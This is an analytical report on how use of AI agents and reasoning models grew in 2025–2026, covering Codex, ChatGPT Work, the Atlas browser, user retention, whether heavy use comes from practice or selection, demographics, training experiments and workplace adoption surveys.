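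Other things changed too. GPT-5 became the default for free accounts (BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*), so free users got a stronger model as well as a simpler choice. OpenAI also raised Plus subscribers' reasoning limits after they complained (TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit*). Some people were probably just trying out a heavily advertised model. But the automatic switch was broken for much of launch day, which may have lowered the new figures.

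Fast Company (2025) concluded from Altman's post that many people weren't using AI fully. But even when the software chose whether to use a reasoning model, 93 percent of free users and 76 percent of Plus subscribers didn't use one on a given day. Either the software classified most everyday questions as easy, or OpenAI had set it to save computing power.

The figures also reflect what people received rather than what they asked for. Someone who typed the same question as the week before but got a more carefully reasoned answer counts as a new user of reasoning, and as a deeper user by OpenAI's token measure.

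Keen users disliked losing control. Many were angry that older models had disappeared, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Less than a week after the launch, they could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", with up to 3,000 Thinking messages a week, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). Altman still expected most people to want Auto.

By August 2026, OpenAI had largely returned to manual selection, with the Think button for free users and a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers. If automatic selection caused most of the increase in 2025, the share of people who use reasoning should have fallen since then, unless a visible button gets more people to use it than a menu of model names did. New figures from Altman would settle the question.

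### Codex leaves the command line

Codex began with typed commands only, but in early February 2026 OpenAI released a desktop app for the Mac and opened Codex to people on the Free and Go plans. A Windows app and an update for office work followed. The table shows OpenAI's own counts of how many people used its agents each week. From July, the counts include ChatGPT Work.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Main changes since the previous count |
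|---|---|---|
| Early February | under 1 million | – |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Mac app, free access, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| End of May | 5 million | Windows app, update for office work |
| 12 July | 6 million | GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work, merged desktop app |
| 21 July | 10 million | Higher usage limits |
| 29 September | 35 million | GPT-6 Astra |

The growth in spring is hard to attribute to the app alone. Fortune (2026) reported in March that more than a million people had downloaded it, and that weekly users had more than tripled with the release of GPT-5.3 Codex. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than sixfold growth since the launch of the desktop app. Free access came with the Mac app, and the app and the model came out at about the same time, so either could explain the totals equally well.

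Comparing programmers with everyone else helps to separate the effect of an easier desktop app from that of better models. Both groups got the same models, but programmers were already comfortable with typed commands, so the app should have made much less difference to them. If ease mattered, use should have grown faster among people who don't program.

OpenAI reported that "knowledge workers", who use Codex for things like reports and spreadsheets, made up about 20 percent of its users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Johnston and colleagues also found faster growth among non-developers, in both employer and individual accounts. Giving free accounts access to Codex can't explain the growth in employer accounts, so price was not the only cause.

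But programmers used Codex much more as well. At companies where OpenAI could see job titles, Codex's share of the average engineer's output tokens rose fivefold between January and June, to 26.8 percent. Most of that increase must have had causes other than an easier interface, such as better models, new company policies or colleagues' recommendations.

A fast growth rate from a small base can also sound more impressive than it is. Suppose Codex has 4 million developers and 1 million knowledge workers, and the first group grows by 10 percent a month and the second by 30 percent. In the next month it gains 400,000 developers and 300,000 knowledge workers, so most new users are still developers.

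Johnston and colleagues' classification may exaggerate the difference. They labelled each person by their use in the 30 days before 11 June, then traced that person's use back to 2025. Someone who wrote code in January and slides in June would count as a non-developer throughout. Someone who tried Codex in March and gave up would have no recent requests to classify. If the comparison left such people out, it would make growth look steeper for any group in which many people had tried Codex and given up.

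Growth among non-developers is the best evidence that making Codex simpler brought in people who wouldn't have used it otherwise. But how much of that growth came from the app is unclear, because the models may have improved more at office work than at programming, and OpenAI was adding plugins at the same time.

### Three months inside OpenAI

The change was faster among OpenAI's own staff. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of its engineers' AI use, measured by output tokens, while departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used it. Codex's share in those departments reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month.

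These were largely the same people doing the same jobs, so the change is hard to explain by need. Price doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use. They must already have had work in January that they could have given to an agent but didn't.

However, this tested more than the effect of design. Johnston and colleagues note that the change coincided with an internal effort to use Codex throughout the company, including training sessions and regular feedback. The tools were also improving. Employees of the company that makes Codex may have felt some pressure to use it, even when it didn't suit the task.

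The rise from 20 to 75 percent also overstates how much work moved, because agents write far more than chatbots. Suppose an average Codex task produces *k* times as many tokens as an average chatbot request. If *s* is Codex's share of tokens, its share of requests is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If *k* is 10, an employee whose Codex share rose from 20 to 75 percent of tokens went from sending Codex about 2 percent of their requests to sending it 23 percent. That is still a very large change in a month, but the employee would be sending most requests to the chatbot. The published shares are averages across employees, so some people may instead have switched almost completely while others barely switched.

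At other companies, the average legal worker with an employer's OpenAI account produced only 1.9 percent of their tokens in Codex in June. Codex accounted for 17.6 percent of all the tokens these workers produced, so a small number of them must have used it heavily. Some of the others may not have had permission to use it. But the Codex app was as easy to use outside OpenAI as inside it, so the gap between 1.9 percent and more than 75 percent must be mostly due to things other than ease of use, such as training, colleagues, permissions and pressure.

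### ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work is closer to a pure change of design than the Codex app was. It uses the same underlying agent system as Codex, according to Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026), so mainly the presentation was new. The couple with a year of bank statements could have given them to Codex in June if they had been willing to open a product made for programmers, and in July they could do the same in an app called ChatGPT.

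鲍 points out in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that Anthropic's Cowork had already tried something similar. ChatGPT Work had the advantage of being part of ChatGPT, so many people would see the new agent without looking for it.

Growth sped up immediately after the launch. Weekly users had risen from 5 million at the end of May to 6 million on 12 July, three days after the launch. Nine days later, OpenAI announced 10 million. Something about the launch must have caused such a sharp increase.

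The effect of usability is hard to isolate because OpenAI launched almost everything at once. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) lists three new models in fourteen configurations, a merger of the ChatGPT and Codex desktop apps, and agents that run in the cloud. OpenAI also repeatedly reset people's usage allowances and temporarily removed the five-hour limit. 董 argues in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that combining the products significantly lowered the barrier to using them. That is plausible, but a better model and a bigger allowance would have attracted people too.

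Altman's figures suggest that much of the early surge came from people who already used agents. Use of the agents rose by a factor of about 2.5 in the week to 14 July. The number of users rose from between 5 and 6 million to about 8 million, a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. If these figures cover the same period, use per person rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. New users usually start with small tasks, so this increase probably came mostly from existing users running more or longer jobs, which resetting allowances would encourage.

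The surge also made the product slightly worse for a while. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak, and OpenAI warned of interruptions. The company also cut the amount of text the model could handle at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the higher limit had caused unexpected charges.

The promotion can't explain all of the later growth. OpenAI restored the five-hour limits for Plus subscribers on 24 August, according to a headline in WorldPing's *‘The world seems to be ready’*. Yet by 29 September, Work and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion (IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026)). Most of the people who joined over the summer were probably trying an agent for the first time, and limits on heavy use would matter little to them.

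The 35 million figure combines both products, so it doesn't show how many people use Work. The two have also become harder to count separately because they share an app and an agent system. The figure also doesn't show how much each person does.

### Atlas and agent mode

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. People could open ChatGPT beside any page to summarize it or compare products, which spared them from having to copy text from the page into a chat. An "agent mode" could also click through websites for them. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch.

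OpenAI's Atlas made AI easier to use only for people willing to switch browsers. At first it ran only on Macs, as Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) reports, so most computer owners couldn't try it. Those who could had to give up a browser that already worked, which casual users have little reason to do. In a statement quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI thanked those who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

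Leaving was also awkward. OpenAI (2026) gave people about 30 days to move. They could export their bookmarks but not open tabs or logins, so they had to sign in to every website again. People who had followed OpenAI's suggestion to do more with agents had to rebuild part of their routine, while those who had kept their old browser lost nothing. Changes like this give casual users a reason to wait before learning a new AI product.

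Agent mode had other problems besides being difficult to use. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reduced the agent's "laziness" and made it more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026)). Even if an agent is easy to start, stopping partway through a long job means it fails at the kind of task where it should be most useful. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI's earlier agent mode also lost most of its users. If that is right, many people who found an agent easy enough to try didn't find it useful enough to keep using.

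Atlas's closure doesn't prove that people rejected the idea of an AI browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a reshuffle while OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, also argues that OpenAI changed its strategy rather than giving up. Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex* reports that OpenAI had already planned to combine the three products to reduce fragmentation.

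Both interpretations are partly right. OpenAI kept the browsing agent, so it evidently still thought people would want it. But if Atlas had attracted many loyal users, the company would have had a strong reason to keep the browser available or give them more time to leave. Comparing Atlas with ChatGPT Work suggests that where a company puts an agent matters a great deal. People had to find Atlas, whereas Work appeared in a product they already used.

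### Trying an agent and keeping it

A count of weekly users can't distinguish an agent that people keep using from one that many people try once. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) makes this point about the July figure, which gives little idea of how often people return once the novelty fades. If *r* is the share of one week's users who come back the next week, then

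next week's users = *r* × this week's users + new users

Between 21 July and 29 September, weekly users of Work and Codex grew from 10 million to 35 million, or about 13 percent a week if growth was steady. The table shows how many new users that growth would have required at three hypothetical weekly return rates, assuming that anyone who misses a week doesn't come back.

| Users who return the next week | New people needed in ten weeks | Share of everyone who tried an agent still using one |
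|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 million | 65% |
| 70% | 81 million | 38% |
| 50% | 119 million | 27% |

OpenAI could announce 35 million weekly users whether most people who try an agent keep using it or nearly three-quarters have stopped. In the first case, the main task is to get more people to try one. In the second, making the product easier to find would mostly produce more people who try it and leave.

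Treating a missed week as quitting is too strict for agents. Someone who uses an agent for a monthly budget would seem to quit and come back every month, even though they had found a lasting use for it. Monthly return rates would be more informative, especially if OpenAI reported them separately for people who joined before and after the July launch. A simpler product that attracts less committed people should have a lower return rate at first, even if it is better for everyone.

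### How much of the gap has easier design closed?

Easier design has closed only a small part of the gap. From the end of May to the end of September, OpenAI's agents gained about 30 million weekly users. Even if simpler products had caused all of that growth, the new users would equal only one in 40 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The effect of easier design must be smaller than that, because better models, free access and larger usage allowances also brought people in, and many of the new users were presumably programmers.

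That is the effect so far, after less than three months of ChatGPT Work. The number of agent users grew several times faster than the number of ChatGPT users, so the share who use agents was still rising at the end of September. At this pace, the product could reach many more people by the middle of 2027.

Automatic model selection reached a much larger share of people, and faster. Within days of GPT-5's release, the share of Plus subscribers who used reasoning on a given day rose by 17 percentage points. These subscribers didn't have to find a new product, think of a task or grant access to their files. OpenAI can make reasoning the default for hard questions, but it can't choose which tasks people delegate or which files they share.

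## Who becomes a heavy user, and is it practice or selection?

People who have used AI for longer do more with it and seem to get better results. Much of that difference probably comes from who signed up early and stayed, because the best study to follow the same people over time found that their habits barely changed in six months. Short training sessions can get more people to use AI for a task, but no published trial appears to show that training turns casual users into heavy ones.

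### Learning, or just staying?

People who started using a chatbot a year ago may send more messages than newcomers because they have learned what AI is good for. But they may also have been more interested from the start, and others who started then but gained little may have stopped using it.

A group can look as if it is learning just because its light users quit more often than its heavy ones. Imagine that 100 people join, of whom 80 send 2 messages a day and 20 send 10. The average is 3.6. Within six months, 40 of the light users and 2 of the heavy users quit. The average among the 58 who remain is about 4.5, a quarter higher, although none of them sends more messages than before.

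Following the same people from their first day solves this problem, as long as researchers compare each person with their own past. But it doesn't show whether the people improved or the product did. To find out, researchers can compare people who joined at different times. If people who join in June immediately use the product the way January's newcomers had learned to use it by June, practice is probably not the cause. Randomly assigning people to training is the best test, because the groups should start out equally keen.

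Without randomization, training can look far more effective than it is. HR Dive reports a survey in which 93 percent of employees who had received AI training used AI at work, compared with 57 percent of those who had not. But employers tend to train people whose jobs involve AI, and keen employees are more likely to sign up.

### What long-standing Claude users do differently

Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other users, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The long-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. For each additional year since sign-up, users' prompts also required almost one more year of schooling to understand.

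They were more successful too, with Claude itself judging whether each conversation had succeeded.

| What Anthropic held constant | Extra success among long-standing users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 percentage points |
| The specific task | About 3 points |
| The task, model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

Holding the task constant means comparing, for example, only people who asked for a financial analysis of a company. This rules out the simplest kind of selection, in which early users bring easier or more suitable tasks. It doesn't rule out differences in expertise, because a finance director will probably give better instructions than a student on the first day, even if both ask for the same analysis.

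The tasks people use AI for suggest that early and late joiners are different kinds of people. Tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising, while tasks with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Sign-ups also increased around February, bringing in more casual users. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that its data leave out everyone who quit.

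Axios' *America's next class war* nevertheless describes the findings as "a skills gap hardening into a class gap". It mentions the selection problem but tells readers they can escape the gap by experimenting. That may be good advice, but a difference of 3 to 5 points in one week's conversations is weak evidence for it.

Long-standing users were also less likely to hand Claude a task with a single instruction, and more likely to go back and forth with it. So experience doesn't seem to lead to more delegation in a chatbot, though some experienced users may delegate in Claude Code instead.

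### Do the same people change?

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of people who opened ChatGPT accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. Six months after signing up, they sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task that OpenAI distinguishes. The data end on 31 May, so the six-month figures can only cover people who joined by the end of November.

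The doubling is much less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried. That number can't fall. Suppose someone regularly uses ChatGPT for ten kinds of task, each with a 50 percent chance of coming up in a given month. In the first month they would do five of them, on average. After six months, the number they had done at least once would be

10 × (1 − 0.5⁶) ≈ 9.8

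Their count would nearly double without any change in their habits.

OpenAI also leaves out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, because it needs a starting level for the comparison. This removes people who opened an account and never started using it, and those who started late and became regulars. The results therefore describe only people who started using ChatGPT soon after signing up. It is also unclear how OpenAI treated people who quit later. If it dropped them, some of the 50 percent increase could come from their departure. If it counted them as sending nothing, those who stayed must have increased their use by more than 50 percent.

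The rise in messages is still the best sign that people use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. Part of the rise may have other causes, since ChatGPT improved over those months and AI use grew generally. Comparing new users in May with new users in October would help show how large that part is.

Hicke and Tomlinson made this kind of comparison with their Bing Copilot data from 2024. Individual users changed very little, but Copilot users as a whole seemed to become more sophisticated, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits from those of earlier users. Between April and September, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6 to 12 percent.

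As each person kept using Copilot, their sentences grew 6 to 10 percent longer and their task completion rate rose by at most 2 percent. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. People made 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of request in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This is compatible with the doubling OpenAI reported, because the total number of things someone has ever tried can keep growing while they do fewer different things each month.

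These results come from one chatbot two years ago, and averages would hide people who changed in opposite directions. But the data follow individuals over time and compare people who joined at different times, so they are stronger evidence about the effect of practice than Anthropic's snapshot.

People may form habits with AI within days. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied public chat logs and found that people settled into ways of wording requests within three to five sessions. Those who tried more varied approaches early on were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the model changed, users began to experiment again. The logs include an unusual number of expert users and no measure of success, so they can't show whether experimenting made anyone better at using AI.

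If habits form this quickly, people may learn little from months of ordinary use, while a new model or product could prompt them to try something different. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments moved rapidly to Codex during a company-wide push, which fits this pattern.

### Knowing the subject or knowing how to code

Skill with AI may depend less on time spent using it than on what people already know about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, Claude rated the person's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

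An accountant who has never programmed in Python can therefore count as an expert. In Anthropic's example, the accountant tells Claude exactly which rules a program must follow to reconcile the accounts, then notices a case the program gets wrong.

"Verified success" in the table means Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The occupation figures cover only sessions that produced code.

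| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediates to experts | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| People in software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| People in other occupations | 29% | 88% |

The comparison by expertise controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the person worked in software. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond the novice level. When novices ran into trouble, they abandoned 19 percent of sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

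The figures suggest that people don't need a programming job to succeed with a coding agent. They don't establish Anthropic's broader conclusion that knowledge of the subject matters more than coding skill, because many people in other occupations may still know how to program, as a lot of scientists do. The expertise rating also includes technical knowledge when the task is technical, so in many sessions knowing the subject means knowing how to code. For example, an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

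The rating may also partly reflect how well the session went. Someone whose project is going smoothly has fewer mistakes for Claude to correct, so they may look more expert. That would make the benefit of expertise look larger than it is.

The study can't show whether people improve with practice, because it includes fewer than two sessions per person on average. Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and everyone else, but the models also improved. The five-point gap between the two groups stayed the same.

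If Anthropic is right about subject knowledge, a couple making a budget from their bank statements would benefit more from knowing roughly what they spend than from learning to program. People would also often have the relevant skill before they start using AI, so selection would be a larger part of the explanation.

### Age, education and income

The clearest evidence on which workers use AI comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025, of whom 52 percent had used generative AI for work. The table shows how much more likely some groups were to have adopted it than workers who were similar in occupation, industry, company size and other respects.

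| Comparison | Difference in adoption |
|---|---|
| Aged 20–29, compared with 50–59 | 32 points |
| Aged 30–39, compared with 50–59 | 23 points |
| Four-year degree, compared with high school | 13 points |
| Doctorate, compared with high school | 33 points |
| Men, compared with women | 7 points |
| Higher income | No clear difference |

High earners did use AI more before these adjustments. Their jobs and education seem to explain the difference, which suggests that money was not a major obstacle for Korean workers. The gap between younger and older workers is harder to explain this way, because it was large even within similar jobs.

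These characteristics were much better at predicting who used AI than how much users gained from it. Among workers who had used AI in the past week, age, gender and income made no clear difference to the share of working time saved. Those with less work experience saved slightly more, by about one percentage point for every ten fewer years of experience. This suggests that an older worker who takes up AI gains about as much as a younger one in a similar job, though time saved is not the same as depth of use.

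### Does gender parity extend to agents?

Men and women in the United States are now equally likely to use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's February 2026 poll. Two years earlier, the gap was 11 points. People with typically feminine first names sent just over half of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's September data.

Other evidence shows a gap between men and women. ABC News reports that more men than women in the Pew poll used chatbots daily, and that 9 percent of men used Claude, compared with 4 percent of women. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) describes a Harvard review of 76 sources from more than 100 countries, in which 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used generative AI. The review combines studies from different years, so it could miss a gap that had recently closed in one country.

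Women also use AI less than men at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds a gap of 4.1 points across 35 European countries, concentrated in the jobs where AI is most useful. It suggests that women may simply have adopted AI later than men, in which case the gap should shrink. An earlier survey of Danish workers, reported in Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, found a gap of 20 points.

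OpenAI's figures on first names leave out Codex, so they can't show whether women have caught up in using agents. The limited evidence suggests they had not by early 2026. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 20 percent used coding agents more than once a week. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often*.

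General AI use in the same survey was fairly even. The gap in agent use remained among researchers in the same field and at the same career stage, so differences in their work probably explain only part of it, though men may do more of the quantitative research within each field. Social scientists who volunteer for a survey about AI don't represent the wider population well.

### Does ignorance about AI make people use it less?

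In most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. This counts against the explanation that people use AI lightly because they don't understand it. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests rather than self-ratings. Among 234 American undergraduates, willingness to use AI for writing assignments was about half a point lower on a five-point scale for every ten additional correct answers out of 25.

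They attribute this to AI seeming more magical to people who don't know how it works. In another of their experiments, people with lower scores were keener on using AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as a sense of humor, while people with higher scores were keener on using it for tasks that don't. Preparing a budget or a tax return is closer to the second kind, so people with lower scores may not be keener to use AI for much of the work they could give an agent.

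Only one of the seven studies asked about past use of real AI products. Its 401 participants reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months, and those who knew less about AI reported more use. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed the answers and found that the result depends mostly on less common tools, such as image generators and meditation apps. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, the link was weak and statistically significant only with some sets of control variables.

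Careless answers might explain some of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also have a four in five chance of claiming to have used any given tool, because only one of the five possible answers is "never". Random answers would most inflate the reported use of the less common tools, each of which 65 to 78 percent of participants said they had never used. The researchers screened out people who failed an attention check at the start, which should have reduced the problem.

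Even so, the studies are a reason to doubt that explaining how AI works would make people use it more. The tests mainly measured knowledge of how AI works, such as how a language model learns, rather than practical skill, such as how to get a good spreadsheet out of one.

### Can training make people heavier users?

Several experiments show that a small intervention can get people to use AI. In Chen and Bao (2026), *Training for Technology*, 164 law students took an exam on identifying legal issues, either without AI, with access to it, or with access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used AI from 26 to 41 percent, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone. The benefit seemed to come mainly from getting more students to use AI rather than from making existing users better at it, but the sample was too small to be sure.

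Trying AI once can also have a lasting effect. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, an early experiment by Noy and Zhang, randomly gave some professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the other participants to use it in their jobs. After two months they were 1.6 times as likely, perhaps because the effect had faded or the others had started to catch up. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), giving researchers AI feedback raised their later use of AI tools by about 5 percent within a year.

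More structure does not always help people use AI well. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had 388 employees of a large American retailer work with the same AI tool in different ways. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using AI together produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who used it as they liked.

These experiments measured whether people used AI, how much they used it, or how good their work was. None tested whether training leads casual users to give an agent longer tasks and keep doing so months later. Such a test is needed to tell whether a lack of skill is holding them back.

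A much larger trial may provide some of it. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to short training sessions, emails suggesting uses for AI, both or neither. The researchers, some of whom work for OpenAI, planned to count messages and days of use, and to record whether people used agents such as Codex. They also planned to check whether any increase lasted into the second month, especially among employees who had access to AI but had not made it part of their work. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and its results do not appear to be public yet.

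## Does the workplace draw people into deeper use?

Employees are using AI at work more often, but most use it for only small parts of their jobs. A few heavy users can produce most of a company's AI output, so that output can grow quickly while the typical employee's use changes little.

### What an employer can supply

Suppose one member of the couple with the bank statements is a bookkeeper who checks a company's payments against its bank records every month. This task is much like making the household budget, but it is done under different conditions.

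| | At home | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The couple download their statements | An agent can connect to the accounting system |
| Repetition | Monthly or yearly | Every month, for every account |
| Colleagues | Nobody to copy | Other bookkeepers can share their instructions |
| Permission | The couple decide | The company sets rules, or blocks agents |
| Payment | The couple pay, or use a free plan | The company pays |
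| Review | Nobody else checks | A supervisor or auditor checks the accounts anyway |

Setting up an agent takes time, so it is more worthwhile when a task repeats often or colleagues can share the setup. If setup takes three hours and saves one hour per use, a couple who make a budget once a year need three years to recover the time, while the bookkeeper, who uses it monthly, needs three months. If ten bookkeepers can use the same setup, the company saves more time in the first month than the setup took.

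OpenAI gives the example of a plugin that combines a sales team's methods with access to its customer records, so an agent can draft a proposal for someone to review. It also reports that its leading customers set rules for what agents may do and hold sessions where employees share what works. It gives no figures showing that other companies do these things less.

So far, Codex users with organizational accounts seem to use it only slightly more deeply than those with individual accounts. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week to 11 June 2026, 30.4 percent of users with organizational accounts used at least one skill, compared with 25.7 percent of those with individual accounts. Many people probably use their individual accounts for work, which would narrow the gap.

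Many employers don't supply AI tools. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who used AI for work in March who had provided it. Half used their own subscription or none, 33 percent used a service from their employer, and 11 percent used both their own and their employer's. People who bring their own AI to work probably can't connect it to the company's systems.

### Two hours a week

According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator, 16 percent of US employees used AI in their job every day in August 2026, 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 53 percent used it at least a few times a year.

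Other surveys suggest that even those who use AI at work spend little of their time on it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports results from a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May, 45.2 percent of those with jobs used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 6.3 percent of all working hours. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of users' own time:

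6.3% ÷ 45.2% ≈ 14%

That is five or six hours in a 40-hour week. The survey also estimates time savings equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours, or about two hours a week per user. Similarly, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), more than half of workers who had used AI in the last week said they would have needed no more than two extra hours without it. These are all self-reported estimates, but they are far below what we would expect if most users were handing over whole days of work.

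The most common uses at work are also much like those of casual users at home. Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 51 percent of employees who used AI at work used it for writing and editing and 49 percent for search or research. Only 16 percent used it to automate something. That share was 21 percent among people who used AI at least a few times a week and 8 percent among less frequent users.

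### Tasks that people used to give each other

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is the best recent survey of how much work people hand over to AI. In July, Epoch and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor.

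AI rarely did most or all of a task. Among people who designed software or computer systems, 10 percent said it did, and the share was below 7 percent for each of the other tasks. The headline figure is higher partly because it counts anyone who gave a positive answer for any of the ten tasks. Only 7.1 percent of workers gave the most common answer, analyzing data.

Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because it means more workers said AI had taken over data analysis from a colleague than said AI did most of their own. Many of those who said it had taken over from a colleague probably meant one part of a larger task. Someone who used to ask a colleague to make a chart, and now asks a chatbot, could say this and still do most of the analysis themselves. The survey therefore doesn't show that a fifth of workers use agents.

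People saved time more often when AI did more of the work.

| How much AI did | Tasks that took less time |
|---|---|
| Part of the task | 37% |
| Most or all of it | 53% |

In both groups, about one task in six took longer than before. Epoch AI suggests that working with AI may have slowed people down, or that they may have used it to do more or better work. The difference between 37 and 53 percent doesn't show that handing over more of a task saves time, because people may hand over the tasks that AI already does well.

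Workers kept 66 percent of AI output with minor edits or none. That could mean the output was good, or that they didn't check it closely. Epoch AI found no consistent link between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

### Do employers make people use AI more?

Employees use AI much more often where their employer encourages it. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) describes a February survey of 23,717 US employees. The table covers only those whose employer made AI available.

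| Statement about their workplace | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with our existing systems | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

"Frequent" here means at least a few times a week. These differences are large, but frequent use could be the cause rather than the result. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have made it fit with the company's systems and to have noticed the policy. Employers may also encourage AI most where it suits the work. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already.

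Having AI at work also doesn't remove the reasons people give for not using it. Of employees who had access but never used it, 46 percent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 percent were ethically opposed, and 39 percent didn't believe it could help with their work. A supportive manager might change employees' preference for their current way of working or their doubts that AI can help, but probably not their ethical objections.

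Stronger evidence comes from *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which follows the same people over time, using Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10 percent to over 27 percent. Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, though this could be partly because keen users pay more attention to their organization's strategy.

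Makridis, who works for Gallup, concludes that the growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. On average, 27.9 percent of occasional users had done so by the next survey they answered, compared with 8.4 percent of those who had used AI once a year at most. But in mid-2025 the second group was about three times as large, at roughly 61 percent of employees compared with 20 percent. Multiplying the rates by the size of each group gives

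20% × 27.9% ≈ 5.6% of employees

61% × 8.4% ≈ 5.1% of employees

By this rough estimate, nearly as many new frequent users came from non-users as from occasional users. Some of the non-users may have first used AI occasionally between surveys.

Either way, many individual workers came to use AI more often. This is compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Bing Copilot, which might have suggested otherwise but covered only six months of 2024 and looked mainly at what people asked for. A worker who goes from asking for help with one email a month to one a day has become a frequent user without learning to do anything new.

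### How a few people dominate a company's total

OpenAI's business customers differ greatly in how much they use AI. OpenAI reports that in June 2026, the top tenth of companies produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical companies, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was largest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

OpenAI describes the leading companies as pulling away, but it re-ranks its customers every month by the same measure it uses to compare them, so the top tenth in June may not be the same companies as in January. Use at typical companies also grew, roughly doubling or tripling in a year, depending on the industry.

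A few heavy users could also account for the whole 8.3-fold gap, even if the typical employee at a leading company uses AI no more than people elsewhere. For example, if one in ten of the company's users ran agents and produced 74 times as many tokens as people at a typical company, and the other nine produced the same number as people there, the company's average would be 8.3 times as high.

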